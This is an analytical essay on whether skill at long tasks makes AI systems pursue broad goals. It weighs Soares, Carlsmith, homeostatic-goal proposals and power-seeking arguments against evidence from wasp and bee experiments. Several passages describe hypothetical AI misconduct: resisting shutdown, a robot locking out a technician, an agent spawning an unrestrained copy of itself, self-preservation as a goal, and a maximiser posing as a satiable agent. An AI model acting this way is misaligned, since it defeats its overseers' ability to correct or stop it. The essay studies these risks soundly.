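*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is about a robot that almost never gets stuck. Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that these two observations were more or less the same fact.

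His argument depends on defining wanting "in the behaviorist sense", in which an agent wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The argument is that a long task in a large and partly hidden world will run into obstacles nobody foresaw, and an agent will reliably finish only if it keeps turning back towards its target instead of drifting off to something else. By the definition, this is wanting. Soares says the point seems almost tautological. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has some of it, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves, and by the same standard Brooks's robot Allen had a trace of it.

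The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025) asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Soares's definition of wanting partly avoids this dispute because it concerns only what a machine does. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same point about Deep Blue, which pursued checkmate without any passion for chess. This kind of wanting also differs from what psychologists mean by having a goal. A rat passes their devaluation test if it gives up once the food has lost its value, whereas Soares says an agent wants something if it keeps trying when obstacles appear.

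The argument is hard to dispute when wanting is defined so weakly, but this also limits what it shows. The repair robot that gets past the empty bin wants a working pump, and may want nothing else. A long task does require a long horizon, since a robot that builds a house must keep its goal for months. But the argument gives no reason to think that the robot will keep that goal after the house is finished, or look for other houses to build.

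Soares's more alarming conclusion depends on a second claim, that the target an agent pursues need not be the one its makers trained it on. He says he gives even less argument for this claim. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control once they could. An AI trained on long tasks might likewise end up with a mix of wants that merely correlated with success in training. If its makers then tried to switch it off, they would be one more obstacle for it to get around.

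The human case supports the claim that goals can differ from the training objective, but it is weaker evidence that they become broader. In Soares's own examples, the wants that people acquired are mostly smaller than the design objective, because a want such as a good meal can be satisfied, whereas leaving as many descendants as possible has no natural end. People have also acquired some very large ambitions, so a builder can't count on the error producing smaller, safer goals.

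Resisting shutdown doesn't follow automatically either. A later review of the essay lists three ways to avoid it. An AI that wants to finish a long task could also want to be honest and helpful, strongly enough that this takes priority when the two conflict. Developers could design an AI's goals so that working against its makers never looks attractive to it, though the reviewer doubts that this is practical. Or people could decline to build machines that complete long tasks on their own, and keep a person involved. The reviewer still accepts the essay's central point, and observes that AI's inability so far to run a company, which some investors complain about, also reassures people who worry about its goals.

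The arguments are more persuasive together than separately. Kitchens and workshops produce problems that no builder has listed, as Kirsh says. A robot that solves them must persist and must learn about things that neither evolution nor an engineer prepared it for. A robot that can do this can find ways to achieve a large goal as well as a small one. Herbert could not have done much harm with a mistaken goal, because it could do little to pursue any goal. The more capable robot's safety depends on its goal, which its makers don't fully control if Soares's second claim is correct. This makes broad goals a serious risk of wide competence, but it doesn't show that competence requires them.

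### Long-run ends that no component wants

One reply to Soares is that a system can achieve a distant goal that none of its components has. Companies often do this. A firm may spend ten years building a railway tunnel, overcoming floods and strikes, while most of the people digging are working for their wages.

An engineer could build the repair robot in a similar way. One component would answer questions such as "which action is most likely to stop this pump leaking?" A simple program would carry out the answer, check the result and ask again. This robot could get past the empty bin. But the question-answering component would also answer if someone asked how to make the pump leak, so people could redirect the whole robot by changing the question.

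Soares's definition still applies to the robot as a whole, which does keep turning back towards its target. People who make this reply can accept that, but they deny that this kind of wanting is enough to justify the usual fears about AI. Those fears also assume that people can't change what the system pursues. If a robot's goal is a line of text in a file, people may be able to change it, provided that nothing in the robot works to protect the file.

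As Squirt illustrated, a system may do things that none of its components aims at. Suppose a technician keeps opening the pump to inspect it, and each inspection starts the leak again. A component that ranks actions only by their chance of stopping the leak may rank locking the workshop door first, and the program would then lock it. This could happen even though the component has no stake in the pump and the goal is narrow. The builder would therefore have to limit how the robot may pursue its goal, as well as the goal itself.

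## The view that flexible intelligence can serve limited wants

A third view is that a good repair robot must replan and persist but may not need to want anything more than a working pump. On this view, intelligence determines how many ways an agent has of getting what it wants, but not how much it wants. Bostrom, whose convergence thesis underlies much of the worry about ambitious machines, also holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal.

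Insects are attractive evidence for this view because they seem to do more than follow fixed routines. Bumblebees in laboratories have learned to pull strings and roll balls for sugar water, which flowers never required of their ancestors. But a bee that has learned to pull a string still wants sugar water and still flies home when it has a load. If evolution could make an animal's methods flexible without changing its wants, an engineer might be able to do the same. The resulting robot could find a way around an empty parts bin without trying to collect more parts than it needs.

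### How sphexish a capable agent may stay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one reason to doubt that capable agents must become single-minded planners. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean agent, the goal sits in one place, and the agent's knowledge and planning would serve any other goal put there equally well. A messy agent acts on a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, so its goal is hard to separate from its skill.

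Carlsmith thinks messiness is closely related to being "sphex-ish". He treats sphex-ishness as a matter of degree and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do a task they have never tried, but may also take a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar.

Carlsmith argues that an agent that must adapt to many environments benefits from explicit reasoning, while one that must act quickly in a narrow range often does better with rules of thumb. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency. Since every real mind has limited resources and has met a limited range of environments, becoming less sphexish doesn't always improve its performance. He concludes that AI systems at about human level, and even somewhat above it, will plausibly remain sphexish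 to some extent.

He qualifies this conclusion by noting that messy agents can still seek power, as people do. He also counts generality among the strongest reasons to expect AI that is not sphexish, because people want systems that can do many things and cope with new obstacles. And a sphexish agent can have large goals, since a trader who works entirely by instinct may still want a billion dollars.

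Messiness might nevertheless make limited wants more stable. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who plans to donate his wages, and Fred simply loves the work. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion interferes. When motives and skills are entangled like this, giving an agent a new goal may also require changing many of its habits and skills. A bee's skills are plausibly tied to flowers in the same way, so they would be hard to redirect. But an engineer would also find it hard to correct a messy robot's wants if they turned out to be wrong.

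### Goals with a set point

The other part of the view is that a want can include a level that counts as enough. A homeostatic goal is a goal of keeping some quantity within a range, as the body does with its temperature. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving machines several such goals at once. Each quantity has a set point, and the agent tries to keep a total loss as small as possible:

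loss = w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − sₙ)²

Here x is the present level of a quantity, s is its set point, and w is the weight given to its importance. Too much of a quantity adds to the loss just as too little does. Squaring makes one large deviation count for more than several small ones.

Suppose a bee colony is four units short of pollen and one unit short of water. With equal weights, the squared shortfalls add up to a loss of 16 + 1 = 17. One more unit of pollen would cut the loss by 7, and one more unit of water would cut it by 1, so the colony should gather pollen first. When both stores reach their set points the loss is zero, and one more unit of either would raise it to 1. An agent that maximised the total amount of pollen and water would gain one point for every unit, however much it already had. It would never have a reason to stop, and it would gather whichever was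 easier to get, even though, as Pihlakas observes, eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink.

Limited goals do not restrict how cleverly an agent can pursue them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes learning agents whose "drive" is the distance of their internal state from a group of set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so the same meal rewards a hungry agent and penalises a full one. In one simulation, a bell rang before each spell of cold, and the simulated animal learned to start shivering at the bell, before its temperature fell. These agents can also accept a larger deviation now to reduce the total deviation over time, much as a body runs a fever to fight an infection.

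Maximising this reward over time is equivalent to minimising deviation over time. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. For any path that ends at the set point, the definitions give:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted deviation

A homeostatic agent's starting drive is fixed, so it can earn more reward only by deviating less. It is therefore still a maximiser, but in this simple case its total reward can never exceed its starting drive. A collector that earns a point for every unit has no such limit.

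### Pollen, water and nectar

A real honeybee colony treats only some of its stores this way, most clearly its pollen. *Supplementing honey bee (Hymenoptera: Apidae) colonies with pollen* (Chabert, Morison and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a colony keeps about ten days' supply. When stores fall below the set point, more bees forage for pollen, most of which had been working in the nest. When stores rise above it, some bees stop collecting pollen. Most of these stay in the nest, and only a few switch to nectar. The control is loose, though, since pollen foraging fell only moderately when Chabert and colleagues packed a kilogram of pollen, more than three weeks' supply, into a colony's combs.

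Honey bee colonies usually store little water and fetch it when they need it. In *The behavioral regulation of thirst, water collection and water storage* (2016), Ostwald, Smith and Seeley heated the brood nests of two colonies with a lamp and controlled their access to water. Water collectors normally stand near the entrance, away from the brood, so they probably don't respond to the heat itself. In one colony, other bees begged the collectors for fluid in 1 of 56 short observations before the heating. During the heating, with the water dish empty, they begged in 15 of 45, and all twelve of the previous day's collectors went out to search the dish. A collector stops fetching water when she can't find a bee to take her load within about five minutes.

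After days of heat without water, one of the colonies also stored very dilute liquid in its combs in the evening, but the liquid was gone by morning. Scarcity seems to have led the colony to keep a reserve, which it doesn't normally do.

Chabert and colleagues note that nectar has no comparable set point. An engineer who used the whole colony as a model would therefore copy two wants that can be satisfied and a want for nectar that stops only when the store is full.

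It is also unclear whether the limited wants in an insect colony belong to the workers or to the colony as a whole. *Integral feedback control is at the core of task allocation* (Schmickl and Karsai, 2018) explains the steadiness of wasp, ant and bee colonies by a "common stomach", a shared store whose fullness individual workers can sense locally. In some wasps, the store is water that certain workers hold in their crops. When it runs low, more workers forage and fewer use it up, and when it is nearly full the reverse happens. The simulated colonies recovered quickly from leaks in the store and from the loss of workers, with no central planner. This fits the view that many limited mechanisms are enough at least as well as it fits the view that flexible intelligence can serve limited wants. It shows that a system can keep its stores steady by simple rules, but not whether a clever planner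 with the same set points would try to do more than that.

### Whether satiable agents make good partners

In online debates about AI, supporters of homeostatic agents argue that these agents would cooperate better than maximisers because people could foresee conflicts with them. A thirsty agent may turn on whoever keeps it from water, but the danger passes once it has drunk. A maximiser whose goal covers the whole future might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for a tiny gain that the partner could not have anticipated. People already deal with satiable agents, such as landlords who want rent to pay for food and status, and use contracts and audits to handle the obvious temptations.

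Critics answer that predictability is also a weakness. Anyone who knows which quantity an agent keeps steady can manipulate the agent by tampering with that quantity or with its sensors, which would matter a great deal in a war. Supporters reply that opponents can exploit a maximiser's mistakes too. Another worry is that a maximiser could pass for a homeostatic agent, since it would need to act differently only when a rare opportunity came up.

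Even if the supporters are right about predictability, a predictable agent may not be helpful. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, only one of which could reach food. That agent could eat the food or pass it to its partner. Agents that regulated only their own energy rarely shared, and letting them see the partner's energy level made no real difference. They shared when the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to their own. In another simulation, either agent could have an accident and then need the other to feed it. Even then, the agents helped each other only with this coupling.

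Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found much the same with a different controller. In a one-step version of the choice, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it to its partner only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, coupled agents fetched food and carried it to the partner, but when the agents used energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue. These are tiny simulated worlds, with no contracts or reputations to reward cooperation. Still, the results suggest that a builder who wants a considerate robot must make other people's welfare one of the quantities it regulates. Pihlakas recommends this, with zero as the set point for the number of people harmed.

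### Power as insurance

A harder objection is that an agent can never be certain of staying within its target range. A robot that must keep its battery between 40 and 80 per cent may have enough charge today, but its electricity supply might fail next year. A second generator would make a shortage less likely, and control of the local grid would reduce the risk further, but no precaution would reduce it to zero. One critic in the online debate argues that an agent which tries to reduce its chance of ever leaving its range is in effect an unlimited maximiser, and that an agent which does not try will not be very capable.

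A supporter replies that the agent could take a middle course and act only when it predicts that a quantity will leave its range. It would then plan ahead, as the shivering animal does, without trying to push the risk down forever. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related distinction, treating an organism's homeostatic goals as constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. An agent that minimises expected deviation, as in Yoshida and colleagues' theory, gains something from any reduction in risk, although discounting makes distant shortages count for little. An agent that only has to keep the risk below one in a thousand has no reason to reduce it further once it gets there.

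Pihlakas relies more on the number of goals. An agent that put everything into securing its battery would let its other quantities drift out of range. One reader objected that a lazy AI might want exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and find it too much effort to build a fortress around the bin, but could still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness, which would build the fortress. Pihlakas answers that the first agent would be accountable for what its copy did, and that a proper copy would respect the first agent's other goals. This answer works only if those other goals cover the harm the copy might do, and if the agent cares about being held accountable.

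The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives a more general reply in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts a takeover must therefore show that the agent would care too little about everything else to hold back.

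Thorstad is right about where the burden of proof lies, but the values that restrain him concern other people, and a homeostatic robot might have no such values. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), for example, proposes set ranges for a machine's energy, heat and mechanical strain, all of which measure its own condition rather than its work. Self-preservation would then be one of the robot's final goals, and we wouldn't need an argument about instrumental subgoals to explain it. A builder who wanted a limited robot would probably do better to define the set ranges in terms of the task and leave charging to a fixed routine.

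The robot's chance of gaining power also matters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the convergence thesis is a better guide to behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In many other situations, there is no useful way to rank an agent's options by power. A workshop robot has no such chance, so the worry about insurance is weaker for it than for an AI system that could take over a power grid. But this protection depends on the robot's weakness, so it would shrink as the robot became more capable.

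### What would count against the view

The view predicts that the range of things an agent wants will stay the same as it gets better at solving problems. A bumblebee that learned to solve a puzzle for sugar, and then began keeping other bees away from the puzzle even when she was full, would be a small piece of evidence against the view. It would be more convincing to find, across species, that better learners pursued more kinds of goals than poorer learners with a similar way of life.

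Machines allow a cleaner test, because an engineer can hold the set points fixed while improving the planning. It would count against the view if the more capable versions built up reserves far beyond their needs or started to resist changes to their set points. In tests by Pihlakas and colleagues, language models drifted from holding a quantity steady to maximising it, though that result alone doesn't show that greater ability caused the drift.

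Humans are the most awkward case for this view. People get hungry and thirsty like other mammals, but they solve problems better and want much more. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people treat financial targets as set points, but a person who reaches such a target often sets a higher one. We can't tell from one species whether intelligence widened its wants, since people also have language and a long history of competing for status. Still, anyone who expects an intelligent machine to keep insect-like wants should be able to explain why human wants grew.

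## Do insects solve problems they were not built for?

All three views depend partly on what insects do in situations evolution did not prepare them for. The best-known evidence that they cope badly is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

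### The wasp and the cricket

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" from this story. Dennett returned to the story repeatedly over thirty years, and many others, including Brooks, passed it on. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to its origins and found that the evidence was mixed from the start.

Dennett and Hofstadter both quoted the story from a popular 1963 book about the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge appears to have taken it from *The Science of Life*, a survey of biology by H. G. Wells and two co-authors. Their paragraph about the forty trials also mentions an American wasp that did pull her prey straight in after several trials. Wooldridge left out this wasp. He also left out the original experimenter's name, which made the story hard to check.

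The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre ran the experiment and published the result in 1879. Every wasp he tested in one colony kept repeating the routine, and he moved one wasp's cricket forty times before he gave up. But in a second colony, wasps of the same species began to drag the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials. At a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were the exception, which fitted his general view that insects act from instinct and cannot reason.

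Later researchers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on three days. It gave up the routine after about four repeats on two of the days and after seven on the third. In the related genus *Ammophila*, one species repeated the routine up to twenty times and another only three or four times. In the most thorough test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tried to move the prey of each of 31 wasps to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the routine all 15 times, ten broke out of it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

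Keijzer is therefore right that endless repetition is not the rule, but the story has some basis. Of the 22 wasps that either completed Brockmann's test or broke out of the routine, slightly more than half never changed what they did.

The repetition may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps go inside to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would need another way to turn. Brockmann thought that going back in helped keep prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. On steep sand, caterpillars often slide away from the entrance even when no experimenter moves them. One wasp failed six times to grab hers before it slid. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned.

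If a wasp breaks out of the routine, the cricket test shows that she is not completely rigid, but not much more than that. She could break out without understanding what has gone wrong if repeated failure weakened her urge to go inside, much as a timer sent Brooks's robot Allen somewhere else when it got stuck.

### Keeping track of nine nests

The cricket test also covers very little of what digger wasps do. Some *Ammophila* mothers look after several nests at once, each with a single larva, and bring food to each nest in stages. Jeremy Field and colleagues studied them on heathland in Surrey, England. According to the University of Exeter, a mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other wasps. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Mothers feed their larvae in order of age. If a larva dies,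 the mother lays a new egg and moves that nest to the end of the feeding order.

When researchers swapped in a larger first caterpillar, the wasp mother waited longer before bringing more, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*. She based the delay on a fresh check of the larva's needs, not on a memory of the first meal. This supports a weaker claim than the university's, which also credits the wasps with remembering what they fed each larva. According to the abstract, mothers also fed their young out of order when they had more to choose between or when a death had changed the sequence.

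These checks strongly affect whether a wasp accepts prey. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 wasps of one *Ammophila* species at different stages of nesting. Wasps about to inspect a nest refused the caterpillar in 22 of 25 cases. After the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 wasps accepted one. Wasps just starting to dig always refused, but 30 of 33 accepted once the burrow was ready.

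A wasp that throws away a free caterpillar looks rather sphexish, since she will have to hunt for another if the larva turns out to be hungry. On the other hand, the inspection can change what she does next. Oi and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle how much she learns from it, because a simple rule of accepting food after any inspection would produce much the same numbers. Better evidence comes from work that Keijzer describes, in which Gerard Baerends and his future wife built artificial nests out of plaster around 1940 and changed what was in them. The wasps then adjusted how much food they brought, and a single inspection affected their behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next. (This kind of inspection is a separate trip to check on the larva, so it doesn't explain why *Sphex* keeps looking into her burrow.)

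A mother wasp with nine nests is a good example of what evolution can fit into a small brain. But wasps have been feeding larvae for millions of years, so we can't infer from her success what an insect can do with a problem that is new to its species.

### Honeycomb and glass

Honeycomb is a more direct test, because Yudkowsky uses the beehive as an example of something an animal builds without working out how. About two centuries ago, the Swiss naturalist François Huber gave honeybees building sites unlike any they would find in a hollow tree. Gallo and Chittka (2018) revived these largely forgotten experiments in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*.

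Honeybees that nest in cavities normally attach their comb to the ceiling and build downwards. They avoid attaching it to glass, which is slippery. When Huber gave a hive a glass ceiling, the bees built upwards from the floor. When he made both the ceiling and the floor of glass, they started on a wooden side wall and built sideways across the box. Huber then covered the opposite wall with glass while the comb was still growing towards it. Before reaching the glass, the bees turned the comb by 90 degrees towards another wooden surface. To make the bend, they built cells two to three times as wide on the outside of the curve as on the inside.

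Gallo and Chittka estimate that when Huber inserted the glass, the comb was at least 5 cm away from it, a distance that takes bees at least half a day to build. They suggest that the bees may have anticipated where the comb would end up, and may even have something like a "master plan" of the finished structure. Evolution seems unlikely to have given bees a specific response to a sheet of glass.

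Gallo and Chittka also consider simpler explanations. The bees had already encountered glass in Huber's hives and might have learned to avoid it on sight, although a pane in front of a wooden wall is hard to see, especially for a bee. Scouts might have walked to the wall and felt that it was slippery. Builders might also extend the comb towards places where other bees can grip and gather, which would not require any bee to predict anything. Gallo and Chittka want researchers to repeat the experiments and record what individual bees do. Without such records, there is little reason to think the bees were planning rather than following a few rules about surfaces and neighbours.

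One reply to sceptics is that a separate inherited rule for every strange situation would be no simpler than a plan. This is fair, but a few general rules can also cover many unforeseen situations. Bees that spent a week on the space shuttle *Challenger* built straight, parallel combs with cells of normal size in zero gravity, although the cells no longer consistently tilted the usual way. That is impressive, but it may show only that most of the building method doesn't depend on gravity.

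Bees also learn part of how to build comb. When researchers raised young bees in round plastic cells, away from any comb, the bees later built hexagonal cells of very uneven size in odd arrangements. Bees that had spent time with normal comb or experienced workers built normally. Yudkowsky's contrast between inherited and learned skills is therefore too sharp for honeycomb. Still, the bees in all these experiments were making wax comb for a colony, so Huber's results show that bees can adapt the way they build comb but don't show that they can take up a new craft.

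### Strings, balls and a locked box

Since 2016, researchers have given bumblebees tasks further from anything bees do in the wild. Sylvain Alem and colleagues placed artificial flowers out of reach under a clear sheet, with strings attached. Kovac (2026) recounts in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that bees could learn to pull a string for a reward, and that untrained bees could learn how from trained ones. A few bees worked it out without help.

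Alem and colleagues did not think string pulling required insight. Untrained bees failed when the string was coiled, so that the first tugs did not bring the flower closer. A bee that understood the string would have had a reason to keep pulling until the slack was gone. The failure suggests that a bee pulls because it sees the flower move, and that each small movement encourages the next pull.

In the next experiment, from 2017, bees had to roll a small ball to a marked spot to get sugar water. *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* (Milius, 2017) reports that untrained bees quickly mastered the task after watching a trained bee do it three times. They learned better than bees that had seen a hidden magnet move the ball or had seen no demonstration. The trained bee always rolled the farthest of three balls, because that was the only ball that would move during its training. When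 the observers could choose freely, they used the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen rolled.

The observer bees evidently learned more than a sequence of movements. They seem to have learned that a ball on the spot brings sugar, and then got one there more easily. But this may require less thought than it appears to, since a bee that has only become interested in balls and in the spot is quite likely to use the closest ball.

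Some bees could solve the string and ball tasks alone, so it wasn't clear whether watching others let bees do anything they couldn't eventually have discovered. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder puzzle made to test this. To reach sugar water under the clear lid of a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid.

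Bridges and colleagues first gave the box to three colonies that had no trained bees. Two colonies had closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and the third for 24 days. No bee opened a box. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but neither she nor any other bee did anything further with it.

Training a bee to open the box was difficult too. Bees readily learned to push the red tab but wouldn't touch the blue one. They kept pushing the blocked red tab until they gave up. The researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab and then remove it gradually. Even after this training, which took about two days, bees often tried the red tab first.

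The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained observers. Five observers learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step and had spent at most about 13 hours with the boxes, compared with 36 or 72 hours for the colonies. All five had watched a bee that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Five others had watched a partner that made two separate pushes, and none of them learned the task. With so few bees, this difference might be due to chance, but it would be expected if bees find it hard to connect an action with a reward that comes only after another action.

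A bee at the locked box is somewhat like the repair robot with an empty parts bin, because it needs to take a step that doesn't bring the goal visibly closer. Without a demonstration, the bees did not find that step in up to 72 hours.

### A ball under a flower on the ceiling

Two years later, Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees could find such a step by themselves. They based their experiment on Wolfgang Köhler's work of over a century ago, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana. The bee version replaces the banana with a blue artificial flower on the ceiling and the boxes with a plastic foam ball.

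Prisco describes how the bees were prepared in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*. The bees walked around a circular arena about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, which was too low for them to fly in. They first found sugar water in a blue flower on the floor, with the ball lying nearby. Next, the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed it off to reach the sugar water. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor that were the right shape to hold the ball. A bee could reach the flower from on top of the ball but not from the floor.

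Bhambore and colleagues' public data page, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), adds that each bee was tested only once, for at most 15 minutes. About three quarters of the bees with the full preparation solved the problem. Kovac gives the figure as 16 out of 22. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports a success rate of nearly 75 per cent for this test, but gives 16 out of 22 as the result of a later test with a barrier. Either both tests produced the same count, or one of the magazines assigned it to the wrong test.

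Bees in one of the two comparison groups knew the flower but had never encountered the ball, and bees in the other had encountered neither. Prisco reports that neither group could solve the puzzle, but gives no numbers. Loukola's explanation is that a bee needs to know that blue means food and to have overcome its fear of a strange object.

The successful bees had learned that the ball was safe, that it would move, and that moving it could lead to sugar, while the other bees had learned none of these things. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the last lesson was necessary. Testing that would have required a group that had met a harmless, movable ball with no connection to food. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". They had not been trained to roll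 it under the flower, but they had practice pushing it for a reward.

### What hiding the flower rules out

Loukola himself told NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that a bee in the first test might have been playing and put the ball in the right place by chance. Bumblebees like to roll balls even when there is nothing to gain. A bee could also be steering by sight, pushing the ball towards the blue flower because it liked having the two close together, without any idea of what would happen next. The bees that pulled strings seem to have relied on this kind of visual feedback.

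The later experiments dealt with both possibilities. In one, a barrier hid the flower from the ball's starting point. According to Smithsonian magazine, the bee had to find the flower, move the ball through a small opening, put it in the pit and climb on top. NPR reports that about 80 per cent of a new group of bees succeeded in a test with barriers. Another version had three barriers, so a bee had to move the ball through several compartments, and included a control group with no flower.

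In the last experiment, the arena had two compartments, and the bees could see during an earlier visit which one held the flower. In the test, they could not see the flower from where the ball started and had to move the ball into the correct compartment. A bee that moved the ball at random should choose correctly about half the time, so the test can distinguish aimless play from movement towards a remembered place. The researchers recorded where each bee looked before it moved the ball, whether it stopped to look again, and whether it corrected its course.

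According to the summary on the data page, bees still succeeded when the flower was out of sight at the start and stayed hidden while they moved the ball. This rules out steering by sight as a full explanation. Ordinary trial and error is also unlikely, since each bee had only one test and received no sugar along the way from which it could have learned where to push. The bees were not repeating a practised movement either, because in training they had pushed the ball away from the flower and now they had to bring it to the flower.

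But another fairly simple explanation survives all these tests. Suppose a bee has learned that handling the ball leads to sugar, and also remembers where the flower is. It might take hold of the ball and then head for the flower. The ball would end up in the right place, and the bee would climb on it while trying to reach the blue ring above. This bee combines two memories in a useful way, but it never has to work out that the ball will make it taller. The tests with barriers can't exclude this explanation, because remembering a hidden place is exactly what it requires. (Bees and wasps are very good at that.)

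A better test would put the hidden flower on the floor, where a bee could drink from it without the ball. A bee that understood the problem should then leave the ball behind, while one with the simpler habit might bring it anyway. Researchers could also offer bees a choice between an object tall enough to stand on and one that isn't. Bhambore has said the team wants to test whether bees can tell useful objects from useless ones.

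The evidence from bees that rolled the ball without a reward is also ambiguous. Courthouse News reports that some bees did this and treats it as a sign that immediate reinforcement wasn't driving them, but bees that enjoy rolling balls would do the same. The important question is whether bees move the ball to the right place more often when there is a flower, which the control group in the three-barrier experiment was meant to test.

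Loukola calls this "true goal-directed behavior". The experiments partly support that claim in the psychologists' sense of the term. Bhambore and colleagues changed how the bees could get the sugar, and the bees adapted, but in the tests described here they did not make the sugar less valuable to the bees. They could test this by pairing the blue flower with something bitter after the preparation, then giving the bees the ceiling test. A bee with sugar as its goal should leave the ball alone, while a bee acting from habit might still roll it into place.

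Other scientists who commented on the study in the press were enthusiastic. Lars Chittka, who worked on the string, ball and box experiments, compared the bees to a person who sees a broken light bulb, fetches a ladder from another room and brings it back to the right spot. The comparison fits in one respect, since the bee has to remember where the hidden flower is. But it also assumes that the bee understands why it needs the object, as a person understands why a ladder is needed. James Nieh, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, made the more careful claim that bees can remember a hidden goal location and move an object in relation to it, which the evidence supports well.

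Even this is more than one would expect from Yudkowsky's comparison. Bumblebees' ancestors never had to move a platform under a flower, yet most of the prepared bees did it within 15 minutes. The bees also used information about things they couldn't currently sense, which Kirsh thought agents without concepts would struggle to do.

The locked-box experiment suggests that this ability may be narrow. Bumblebees didn't push a blue tab a few millimetres in 72 hours, although others of the same species rolled a ball to a hidden flower. This is probably because the ball-rolling bees already liked rolling balls and had received sugar for moving one, whereas the other bees had no earlier reason to push the tab. If so, a bee can combine actions that it already has some reason to perform, but finds it much harder to discover a useful action that has never been rewarded.

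### Routine and invention

Individual bees also differ in how they work, which may affect how quickly they deal with something new. In *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) gave 35 bumblebees of an American species four kinds of artificial flower they had never seen. One had a bumpy surface, one was folded into a V, and two had a cap that the bee had to push aside or prise off to reach the sugar water.

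Bees that landed on one of these flowers got the sugar in 117 of 132 cases. But McWaters and colleagues note that evolution has partly prepared bumblebees for such tasks, because the bees collect nectar from many complicated flowers. More bees failed on the flower with a cap they had to prise off than on any other design. Plastic ivy and other clutter made bees less likely to land on a new flower, but had no clear effect on whether they solved it once they landed.

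Before this test, each bee had made several trips to the same four plain flowers. Some kept to nearly the same route each time, while others varied it. Bees with more fixed routes took longer to get into the new flowers, and bees that flew faster between flowers got in sooner. A fixed route is efficient while the flowers stay the same, but a bee that relies on one may be slower to adapt when something changes.

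This evidence is fairly weak. McWaters and colleagues examined six traits, and only two clearly predicted how fast a bee solved the flowers. If some bees were simply more inventive, one would expect them to be consistently quicker than others across the four flower designs, but the researchers found no sign of this. The result fits Carlsmith's view that sphexishness is a matter of degree. If it holds up, the degree varies even among bees of one species doing the same job.

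### New means for the same ends

In the experiments with strings, balls and boxes, the bees were trying to get sugar, while the wasps were feeding larvae and Huber's bees were building comb. The insects found new ways to do these things, but there is no sign that any of them acquired a new kind of goal.

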